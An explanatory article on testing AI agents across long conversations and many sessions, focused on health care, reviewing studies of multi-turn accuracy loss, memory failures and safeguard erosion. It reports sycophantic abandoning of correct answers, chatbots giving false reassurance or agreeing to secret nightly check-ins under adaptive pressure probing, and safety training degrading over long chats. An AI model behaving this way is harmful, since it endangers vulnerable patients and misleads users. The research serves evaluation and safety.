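# Longitudinal evaluation of AI agents, with health care as the main case

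## What it means to test an AI agent over time

Longitudinal evaluation means testing an AI agent repeatedly, over many messages, visits or months, to find failures that appear only when something from an earlier contact matters later. It is useful wherever people return to the same agent. The need is clearest in health care, because treating a chronic illness takes years, the facts about the patient change during that time, and an error in one visit carries into the next.

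An invented patient, a woman of 58 with type 2 diabetes, uses a health agent on her phone. In session 3 she asks whether a cold remedy is safe with her tablets, and mentions in passing that penicillin once gave her hives and made her throat swell. The agent answers correctly about the cold remedy. In session 12 she reports that her doctor has cut her metformin, a diabetes drug, from 2,000 to 1,000 milligrams a day because her kidneys are working less well. The agent correctly explains why doctors do this. In session 30 she has an infected tooth. She asks which antibiotic people usually get and whether she should keep taking her metformin. The agent replies that amoxicillin is a common first choice, that she should see a dentist soon, and that she can stay on her usual 2,000 milligrams as long as she is eating and drinking normally.

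This is ordinary advice for a diabetic patient if nothing else is known about her. But amoxicillin is a penicillin, and 2,000 milligrams is the dose her doctor stopped. The reply puts her at risk of a severe allergic reaction and of a build-up of a drug that her kidneys now clear more slowly. A grader who read each of the thirty sessions in isolation could pass every one. The agent might also correctly answer no if asked directly whether someone with a penicillin allergy may take amoxicillin.

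A strict grader could reasonably fault the agent for not asking about allergies in session 30, and a test of that session alone would have caught the omission. Asking would probably have protected her, but it would not have settled the dose as easily, because nothing in her message suggested that the figure on file was out of date. Patients also reasonably expect not to have to repeat what they have already told an agent.

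### What exactly is under test

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) represents a language model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the input context (text and sometimes images) and y is the output. An *agent* wraps one or more calls to the model in a process that keeps some state, uses tools, takes in the results and either continues or stops. The *harness* is the software around the model that makes this process possible. It determines what goes into c, which tools the model may call, where the agent keeps its state and when checks run.

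According to the formula, the reply in session 30 of the invented case can depend only on that session's c and on what training has built into the model. If the harness has not put the allergy in c, the model cannot take it into account, however good its medical knowledge is. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and the model working together. The score applies to that combination, so the same model with a different memory system counts as a different agent in a test.

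A *turn* is one message and the reply to it. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a setup for developers in which the input for each turn contains the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn. The *context window* is the text a model can read at one time, including its own response. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Thirty short chats would easily fit, so a harness could in principle include all of them in the input for the next chat. Years of laboratory results, letters and scans might not fit, and Anthropic warns that more context is not automatically better.

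A *session* is one continuous conversation or visit, after which the agent keeps only what its memory system has stored. By default, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before," according to Anthropic engineers quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat. The *memory store* is the set of records an agent keeps between sessions, often in a database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes it as long-term memory and the context window as short-term memory. The agent can use the allergy from session 3 in session 30 only if the harness recorded it at the time, kept it, and retrieved it at the right moment.

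Most published tests of medical AI involve none of this. In a *single-turn benchmark*, the model gets all the information at once and answers once. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure as "a fixed input, a single response, and a reference answer". In a *multi-session evaluation*, what happens in one session affects what counts as right in a later one. The reference answer for the infected tooth depends on what the patient disclosed in sessions 3 and 12 as well as on the message in session 30.

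### Three time scales

An agent's answers can get worse within a conversation, between sessions, or over the life of a deployed product. Different things change on each timescale, which affects what a tester can hold constant.

| | Within a conversation | Between sessions | Over the life of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | Minutes to hours | Days to months | Months to years |
| Conversation | Grows with every turn | Starts afresh | Starts afresh many times |
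| Stored records | Mostly stable | Gain, lose and contradict entries | Pile up, and may move to a new memory system |
| Patient | Much the same | Changes | Changes, and new patients arrive |
| Model and harness | Normally fixed | Usually fixed | The company replaces or edits them |
| Medical knowledge | Fixed | Usually fixed | Changes |

Within a conversation, the accumulated text is the main thing that changes between turns. It includes the agent's own replies, so a mistake in turn 4 becomes part of the input for turn 5. When the context window fills, the harness may replace older turns with a summary, which can omit a detail while the patient is still talking. The patient, the model and the state of medicine stay more or less constant, so a tester who sees the answers get worse can look for the cause in the conversation. The main competing explanation is chance. A model's output varies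 between runs, so Anthropic recommends several trials of each task.

A patient and her records both change between sessions, but not always at the same time. The entry "metformin 2,000 mg" was accurate when the agent stored it but wrong from session 12 onwards, although nobody had edited it. A test that checked only whether the agent could recall a dose would have given it credit for the error. A restriction can also become outdated. Suppose an allergy clinic had examined the invented patient in the week of session 20 and found that she tolerates penicillin after all. Amoxicillin would then be a reasonable suggestion in session 30, and an agent that still advised against it would be relying on outdated information. Every answer in the key for a multi-session evaluation therefore needs a date.

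An AI agent changes over the life of a product. A company may swap in a newer model, rewrite the instructions or alter the search through stored records while the patient goes on using the same app. These changes interact because engineers build a harness around the weaknesses of a particular model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the assumptions behind a harness can go stale as models improve. In one of its examples, a model tended to finish its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers added resets to the harness. A later model may not need them. Medicine changes too. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical guidelines, treatment standards and regulation among the outside changes to which a health agent has to adapt. An answer that was right at launch can become wrong even if the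 patient, her records and the software stay the same.

The longer the period being studied, the harder it is to tell what caused a change in an agent's performance. If the advice in session 30 is worse than the advice in session 10, the cause could be a lost record, a new illness, an update to the model or some mixture of these. Researchers can separate these causes in a laboratory test, for instance by running one fixed patient history through the old model and the new one. They usually cannot do so by observing a live product, unless the company has logged every change it made.

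### A long task is not a long relationship

Developers often call an agent "long-running" both when it works for hours on one hard problem and when it serves one person for years through many easy ones. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) separates the two cases. A *long-horizon task* takes many steps toward one objective and ends when the agent meets it. A *long-lived setting* contains many objectives and outlasts each of them. Tasks belong to the same setting when one creates, assumes or changes a condition that can affect how the agent should carry out another.

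Repairing a large program may take an agent tens of hours, but it is still one long task. The invented patient's thirty sessions are a long relationship, even though no request in them would take an agent more than a minute.

They differ most in how the agent can tell which information matters. In a long task, the agent can judge by the goal, so a file is relevant if it bears on the repair. In session 3, the goal was to answer a question about a cold remedy, and once the agent had answered it, that goal gave it no reason to keep the remark about penicillin. The remark became important 27 sessions later, under a goal that did not exist in session 3. Dou and colleagues argue that once service continues beyond one task, no current objective fully determines what the agent must notice and maintain. They distinguish work that produces a result for the user now, such as answering the question about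 the cold remedy, from work that keeps shared conditions in order for later, such as entering the allergy in the record. A test that scores only the answer gives no credit for the entry.

Anthropic notes that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns, which is true in both programming and health care. But errors tend to show up sooner in programming, where a task usually ends with tests that pass or fail. In health care, a missing allergy entry can sit in the record for months with no visible effect, and many patients with such a gap will never need an antibiotic.

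For these reasons, a good result on long tasks is weak evidence that an agent will do well in long relationships. Failure on a long task is somewhat stronger evidence that it will do badly, because an agent that loses track of its own findings halfway through one piece of work is unlikely to do better across thirty visits.

### What clinicians mean by continuity of care

The invented agent failed to provide what medicine called "continuity of care" long before language models existed. *Continuity of care* (Haggerty, Reid and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 583 documents from primary care, mental health, nursing and other fields, which used "continuity" in different senses. It defined continuity as the degree to which a patient experiences a series of separate health care events as coherent, connected, and consistent with her medical needs and personal circumstances. Continuity requires care of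 an individual patient, and care over time. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a patient can have thirty sessions with one agent and still experience them as disconnected.

Haggerty and colleagues found three types of continuity in every field they examined. *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* (Markovich, Sela and Grinberg, 2026) states that researchers and clinicians still use these types widely.

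- *Informational continuity* is the use of past events and personal circumstances to make present care appropriate. When a patient leaves hospital, for example, her medication list, pending test results and follow-up plan should go with her.
- *Management continuity* is a consistent approach to a condition that also responds to the patient's changing needs.
- *Relational continuity* is an ongoing therapeutic relationship between a patient and one or more providers.

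The forgotten allergy is a failure of informational continuity. The old metformin dose is too, and it is also a failure of management continuity because the agent's advice conflicted with the doctor's plan. Relational continuity is harder to apply to software because the 2003 definition was written with human providers in mind, and it is an open question whether a patient's familiarity with an app should count.

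According to that review, written records tend to cover the medical condition, while knowledge of a patient's preferences, values and circumstances usually builds up in the memory of the people who treat her. A doctor who failed to write something down may still remember it at the next visit. An agent loses whatever its harness did not store, unless the patient brings it up again or the agent can find it in someone else's records.

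Testing an agent's recall is not enough. Lin and colleagues argue that designers often reduce long-term support to storing, retrieving and summarising past conversations, and so neglect the patient's goals and the agent's accountability for them. Their own framework has four parts: coherence, continuity, adaptation and agency. An agent could recite the invented patient's whole history perfectly and never ask whether she had gone for the repeat kidney test. Safety reviews also need to cover more than recall. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney medicine, lists outdated recommendations that persist and failures to escalate a problem among the events to look for.

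### Why exam questions became the usual test

For most of the short history of medical language models, researchers tested them with questions written for medical students. The best-known collection, MedQA (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*), contains 61,097 multiple-choice questions from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, each with four options and one right answer.

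One of their sample questions describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. A single paragraph gives his sexual history, a recent trip, his type 1 diabetes and insulin pump, his temperature and blood pressure, and his urine test results. The model has to pick chlamydia from a list of answers. This takes medical reasoning, but whoever wrote the question has already done the rest of the work by collecting the facts, checking that they are current and putting them together. The model does not have to recall the diabetes from a conversation about something else months earlier.

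*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of exams to two habits. Machine learning researchers traditionally competed on shared public benchmarks, and they tended to think of models as if they were human candidates, for whom a licensing exam is the natural test. Convenience must have helped, because the questions were free and came with an answer key, and a computer could mark thousands of them. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% used public benchmarks built from exams, most often MedQA. Exams were less dominant in the wider literature. In a separate sample of 142 studies, *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* counted 53 that relied on test questions and 80 that relied on ratings by medical professionals.

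A licensing exam checks that a person has the basic knowledge required to practise. Examiners refined such exams over decades by observing people, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models. For example, examiners do not need to test whether a young doctor can connect what a patient said in March with what the patient asks in June, because people who pass the exam can generally do that with the help of their notes. For a model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, this ability depends on the harness, which the exam does not involve.

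Exam questions are also much less useful than they once were for telling good models apart. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiMedQA, an older suite of medical question sets, as mostly saturated because the leading models have largely mastered recalling medical knowledge. Researchers had by then begun to build tests with many turns, such as AgentClinic, in which an agent works through a case in a simulated clinic. Such tests can expose faults that an exam cannot, including ordering unnecessary tests and reaching a correct diagnosis by an unsafe route. But these systems still deal with a single patient and have no clock, as *Asclepius* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. The patient disappears when the case closes, and no later visit depends on what the agent chose to write down. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test framework for doctor agents that can reuse notes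 from earlier cases, states that once earlier episodes can affect later decisions, an evaluation has to measure how behaviour changes across episodes as well as how good each decision is.

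## How answers and safeguards weaken within one long conversation

Language models often do worse at a task when the user explains it over several messages instead of all at once. Researchers have measured this most carefully outside medicine, on programming and arithmetic. Medical studies have also found that models abandon correct answers when the user keeps suggesting others, and cross safety boundaries that they stayed within at the start. An experimenter can isolate such effects by keeping the task fixed and varying only how the user presents the information.

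### One task, given whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One example is a school arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give his speed, his target and the melting rate.

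A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. The model under test may ask a question, discuss the problem or answer. Whenever it gives a full answer, software extracts the answer and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or when the shards run out, so the model often gets several attempts. For comparison, the same model receives the whole instruction in one message and answers once.

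Splitting an instruction into shards could lose information, which would make the sharded version unfairly hard. To test for this, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on the list, so the rewording explains little of the results that follow.

The main experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: solving arithmetic problems and writing Python functions, database queries, calls to other software, table captions, and summaries of about twenty documents. It used 600 instructions and ran each version ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell by 39% on average when the information arrived in pieces, so a typical model kept about 61% of its single-message score. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for instance,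 fell from 93.0 to 46.0. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered scores.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Suppose a model attempts one instruction N times and receives scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100.

- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of those scores, an estimate of how well the model does when things go well.
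- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the distance between a good run and a bad one.

Sharding the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. For the same instruction, the best and worst sharded runs differed by about 50 points. The paper concludes that models mostly keep the ability to solve the task but become much less dependable.

That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. A model that solves such an instruction in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, which means perfect aptitude and the worst possible unreliability. Three or seven successes would give the same result. A fall from ten successes to six therefore counts entirely as lost reliability, although calling it lost ability would be just as reasonable.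 Either way, a user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better by asking for a summary of everything said so far and pasting it into a new chat.

Translation was an exception. When the simulated user gave them a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they got it whole. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less alone. Laban and colleagues expect performance to drop where new information changes the whole answer, as it often does in medical advice. If a patient asks which antibiotic people usually get for an infected tooth and mentions a penicillin allergy three messages later, the model has to replace its recommendation rather than add to it.

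### Early guesses, and what newer models do

Laban and colleagues favour the explanation that models answer too soon. A model that has seen only the first shard fills the gaps with assumptions, proposes a full solution and then builds on that solution even after the user has contradicted it. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer during conversations, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the same instruction given all at once, as if the model were patching its old attempt.

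These comparisons are between conversations that happened to go differently. Models may make early guesses on the very problems they misunderstand, in which case the early guess is a symptom of the misunderstanding. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They repeated the sharded experiment with five models, then replaced every model reply before the final answer with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

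Erasing the early guesses recovered only roughly a seventh of the loss, which suggests that they did not cause most of it. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the gap between whole and sharded instructions averaged about 0.19. This small average gain combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, erasing the guesses turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a great deal with calls to other software but made programming results worse, presumably because an earlier draft of a program contains work worth keeping. Some of these reversals were due to chance, since repeated runs did not always agree even at the least random setting.

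A model's own replies are therefore one cause among several. Assembling requirements scattered over many messages seems difficult in itself, since models have little trouble with the same pieces in one list. Reminders help somewhat. When the simulated user repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached when given the whole instructions at once.

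Newer models lose less accuracy when instructions are sharded. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a re-test by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and to between 10 and 20% for some models on Python tasks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, all five models still did worse with sharded instructions. The loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored best on whole instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a single-turn benchmark ranking does not show which model loses least.

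Giving a model documents to search does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers overall, but every retrieval method tested still did worse on average when the question came in pieces. *MIRAGE* (2026) reported more favourable results from a non-medical test of whether personal agents still use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. GPT-5's performance was almost stable, while open models deteriorated more.

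### Defending a correct answer and defending an abstention

In the sharded experiments the user only adds true information, but patients also suggest their own explanations, many of them wrong. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer agreeable replies. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that models went along with false medical information at rates of up to 100% when users insisted on it.

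To measure this without an angry or insistent user, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used a "stick-or-switch" method that turns a multiple-choice question into a short conversation. In turn 1, the model chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, the user presents another wrong option and asks whether the model would like to stick to its answer or switch. The conversation ends when the model switches or no wrong options remain. With four options, a full conversation takes three turns.

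They tested 17 models on three sets of questions: MedQA, the licensing questions described earlier; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and difficult published cases from *JAMA*-family journals. Fifteen were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

Their score is the share of questions on which the model has held the target answer at every turn so far:

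C_T = (1/n) · Σᵢ Πₜ₌₁…ᵀ 1(ŷᵢ,ₜ = yᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, yᵢ is the target answer to question i, and ŷᵢ,ₜ is the model's choice at turn t. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the choice matches the target and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies the indicators, a single mismatch sets that question's score to 0 from that turn on. An invented example with four questions shows how this works.

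| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | Target | Target | Target |
| Question B | Target | Target | Switches |
| Question C | Target | Switches | – |
| Question D | Wrong choice | – | – |
| C_T | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

C_T can stay level or fall but never rise. Even if a model holds the target 90% of the time at each of three turns, C₃ is only 0.9³, or about 0.73.

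Guo and colleagues also tested models with the correct answer removed and "None of the above" as the target. The model has to abstain, and keep abstaining while the user suggests one wrong option after another. The test resembles a consultation in which a patient proposes several diagnoses found online and none of them fits.

| Percentage of questions | All options shown at once | Correct answer held to the end | Abstention held to the end |
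|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 |
| MedQA, GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| *JAMA* cases, average of 17 models | 52.5 | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 |

On MedQA, the average drop from the single presentation was 16.4 points for a correct answer and 32.4 points for an abstention. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, the drops on the *JAMA* cases were 2.3 and 29.5 points. Wrong suggestions therefore had little effect on GPT-5.2 when it had a correct answer to keep, but a much larger effect when the right response was to reject every suggestion.

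The reported size of the abstention drop should be read with care because it compares scores on two different tasks. Guo and colleagues describe the drop as a fall from the single-shot abstention rate, but their detailed results measure both drops from the same baseline, which is accuracy when the correct answer is among the options. Comparing the last two columns of the table is safer, and still shows a gap of 16 points on MedQA and 27 points for GPT-5.2 on the *JAMA* cases. Part of that gap comes from models not choosing "None of the above" even in turn 1, because C_T counts those questions as lost too.

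Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, also distort the averages. Each ended near 6% on MedQA in both versions because it switched about half the time, whatever the user suggested. Without them, the average drop on MedQA shrinks from 16.4 to about 7.5 points for correct answers, but only from 32.4 to about 27 for abstentions. Excluding them therefore widens the gap between the two drops and weakens the claim that models in general give up correct answers.

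A model is sometimes right to give up an abstention, as when the patient next suggests the correct diagnosis. In a further test, models first abstained when offered one wrong option, then saw either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 switched to the correct answer 92.9% of the time and to a wrong one 20.1% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rates were 94.4% and 53.0%. Qwen 3 32B switched 47.2% of the time whether the suggestion was right or wrong, which Guo and colleagues call *blind switching*. All three Qwen models and some of the smallest models showed this pattern. Most of the others could tell good suggestions from bad to some degree, but accepted far too many bad ones.

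In the test, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, and the question "stick or switch" may itself suggest that they should switch. Guo and colleagues suspect that training for agreeableness is the cause, but their experiment cannot establish this because it included no version of a model without that training.

### Safeguards in long mental health conversations

In conversations about mental health, a reply can be harmful without containing a factual error, for example by promising an anxious person that nothing bad will happen. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied such replies using 50 simulated patients and three models (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3). Each conversation ran for up to 20 turns and stopped when the model first breached a boundary. Breaches included guaranteeing safety, acting as a doctor or case manager, presenting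 the chatbot as the person's main support, confirming harmful beliefs, condoning self-harm and giving direct medical advice.

The simulated patients applied pressure in one of two ways. Under *static progression*, they followed a prepared path from everyday worries to requests that tested a boundary, whatever the model replied. Under *adaptive probing*, a planner read each reply, looked for signs that the model was becoming less firm, and chose what to try next. One patient was a 29-year-old man who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system. He wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor and keep their talks confidential. Under adaptive probing, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually agreed to strict, confidential check-ins every night.

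| | Static progression | Adaptive probing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Guarantees of certainty or zero risk, as a share of breaches | 56.5% | 48.5% |

The most common failure was reassurance, and direct medical advice was rare. For a person with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, repeated reassurance relieves anxiety briefly but makes uncertainty harder to bear later. Breaches were more frequent in Chinese than in English.

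The breach rates depend heavily on the set-up. The same model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patient profiles, played the patients, planned the pressure and judged the replies, although the researchers checked the logs for a random sample of 20 patients by hand. The hardest requests also come late in the prepared path, so a late breach could mean either that the model's safeguards had weakened or that it had not faced such a hard request before. Adaptive probing produced almost the same share of breaches in half the turns, which suggests that the kind of pressure matters more than the number of messages. An experimenter could separate the two effects by making the same difficult request in turn 1 of one conversation and in turn 15 of another, with no pressure before it.

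OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes it as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI has little reason to invent such a weakness, and it can see real conversations that outside researchers cannot. However, the quoted statement does not include how often this happens.

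In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes meant to catch risk that builds up over a conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Without the rates before the change, readers cannot tell how many unsafe replies remain.

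### Does drift accumulate or level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions soon settles at a roughly constant level instead of growing with every turn. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, their standard of good behaviour. They measured the difference, D_t, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

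They describe the path of D_t with a simple equation:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term g stands for systematic change that depends on the current level of drift, η_t for random variation, and δ_t for the effect of a correction such as a reminder. Fitting a straight line, ΔD = a + b·D, to the changes from turn to turn gives the level at which drift stops growing. The change is zero at that level, so D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4.

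In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that broke those rules. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers reminded them of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence did not keep growing in either experiment. In the customer task, the reminders cut divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the average quality score from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the level at which divergence settled for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

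This is fair evidence against runaway decay over eight to ten turns, but weaker evidence for the "restoring force" that Dongre and colleagues infer from the negative value of b. If D_t varied randomly around a fixed average, with no link between one turn and the next, the fitted line would have a slope of −1, and several of their slopes are close to that. A series this short would also hide a slow upward trend. The models were small, they played the customer rather than the assistant in the more realistic task, and no test involved medicine or safety.

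The opposing results also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Dongre and colleagues measure how far a model has strayed at a given turn, while Guo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measure whether it has failed at any turn so far. The share of conversations with at least one failure can only grow as turns are added. Even if a chatbot's chance of crossing a boundary stayed at 10% per turn, it would cross at least one in 88% of 20-turn conversations, which is also the rate Cheng and colleagues observed. Testing whether the chance per turn, known as the hazard, itself rises requires survival analysis.

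The cumulative risk may matter more to a patient, because one reply condoning self-harm is a serious failure even if the model behaves as well on average at turn 20 as at turn 2. The distinction also affects the developer's remedy. Limiting the length of a chat would reduce the risk per conversation in both cases, but if the chance of failure per turn is constant, a patient who starts a new chat faces the same risk again.

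### How closely scripted pressure resembles what patients say

Spreading information over several messages is broadly realistic. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people asked to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. Releasing exactly one fact per turn is artificial, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, but performance also fell when the instruction was split into two shards, which suggests that the exact rhythm matters little. Their simulated user is also more helpful than many patients, because it eventually supplies everything the model needs, whereas patients often do not know which facts are relevant.

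Wrong suggestions are common in real consultations too, but nobody goes through every wrong option of an exam question one by one. A factorial study by Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) found that exam-style benchmarks overestimate the bias that earlier chat introduces. The simulated patients of Cheng and colleagues are even further from ordinary use. A frightened person may well ask for reassurance ten times, but the simulated patients also have a planner that studies the replies for signs of weakness. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in the population.

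*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses real exchanges, not scripted ones, from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. Five models were given the patients' opening questions and follow-ups from 238 threads, one at a time, and GPT-4o scored each reply against the physician's on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores fell over successive turns and then levelled off, even though nobody was trying to mislead the models. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening question, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second, then stayed at around 60. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3.

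To find out why, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with physicians' answers and asked the follow-up questions again. If the models' own mistakes had misled them, this should have helped. Claude Haiku improved slightly, to 50.8, but GPT-5 dropped from 59.0 to 50.0 on the third question. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline occurs because follow-up questions are harder.

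This fits the small effect that Li and colleagues found when they erased earlier replies. It does not conflict with the sharded experiments, where the task is the same in both conditions, so difficulty cannot explain the loss. However, the replacement changed the length of the earlier answers as well as their quality. The physicians wrote 62 words on average and GPT-5 wrote 386, so the replacement also removed a lot of material that GPT-5 could have built on. A more direct test of difficulty would put the third question and all the relevant facts into a single message.

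GPT-5 was also wrong more often after a wrong answer (38.6% of the time) than after a correct one (6.3%). Munnangi and Savage interpret this as one error leading to the next, but some threads concern harder medical problems than others, and a hard problem would produce several wrong answers in a row even if no error caused another. The patients in the forum threads were also replying to a physician, so their follow-up questions are not evidence of how people react when a chatbot has just told them something false or agreed too readily with their fears.

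## How stored information goes wrong between sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called AgingBench to test how well ten memory systems preserve an agent's stored records over 50 or more sessions. The benchmark's simulated users keep track of research papers, household budgets, software projects and travel plans, not medical information, so the invented patient with diabetes below only illustrates what it measures.

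### The memory pipeline

A remark from one session can affect an answer in a later one only if three steps succeed: writing, retrieval and use. In symbols:

M_{t+1} = W(M_t, H_t; θ)

C = R(q, M)

a = U(q, C)

Here M_t is the memory store before session t and H_t is the conversation in that session. The writing step W combines them into a new store. The settings of W, θ, include the prompts, any word limit and the language model it uses. When a question q comes up later, the retrieval step R selects records C from the store M, and the model uses them (U) to produce the answer a.

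For the invented patient, the agent had to turn a passing remark about hives into a record in session 3 (W). In session 30, it had to find that record when asked about a tooth, though the question mentioned neither penicillin nor allergies (R). It then had to connect the allergy with amoxicillin (U). A failure at any step would have produced the same bad advice.

Memory systems differ in how much of this they leave to a language model. *Plain retrieval* stores every exchange word for word and searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question. A *rewriting memory* is a single text or notebook that a model revises after each session. The harness puts all of it into the context window, so there is no retrieval step. *Extraction* systems, such as Mem0, use a model to pull short facts out of the conversation and later search those facts.

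### Four ways a stored fact can fail

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms, which they call forms of aging.

*Compression* is the loss of detail when a model writes or rewrites the memory. The note from session 3 might begin as "penicillin caused hives and throat swelling" and, after several rewrites, say only "some drug reactions". *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts". In the paper's tests, one system recorded that a fictional character builds clockwork machines when motivated but omitted that his motivation had to be at least 8 out of 10. Medical advice often depends on such thresholds, including the level of kidney function below which a patient must stop metformin.

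*Interference* can occur even when the store is complete and no fact has changed. Suppose the patient also mentions her husband's reaction to sulfa drugs, her dog's tablets and a friend's bad experience with an antibiotic. A search in session 30 may return all of these but not her own allergy.

*Revision* failures concern facts that change. The agent may have a patient's old and new metformin doses on file and answer with the old one. It is harder for the agent to give information that nobody ever stated, such as how many times her dose has changed this year, because it has to use the whole series of updates. A memory system can also make the opposite error and replace something that is still true. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) reports that one system filed a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health, then overwrote it when the user caught a cold.

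*Maintenance* losses result from changes the company makes to the agent. If it replaces the model that rewrites the patient's notes, the new model may drop the allergy the first time it revises them. Clearing old records or moving them to a new store could also lose the allergy, but the main experiments tested only a change of model.

### How AgingBench builds a history

The benchmark's generator starts with a set of facts. Each fact, such as a user's library membership number, has a subject, a relation, a value and a session in which the user states it. A fact that changes has a *version chain*, a dated series of values. The generator also adds competing facts, such as the membership numbers of an uncle and a cousin, and inserts everything into ordinary conversations about the user's affairs. Because the values are dated, the software can compute the correct answer for any checkpoint. The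 correct answer for one user's coworking space, for example, is ZenCubicle at session 8 and OrbitHaven at session 200.

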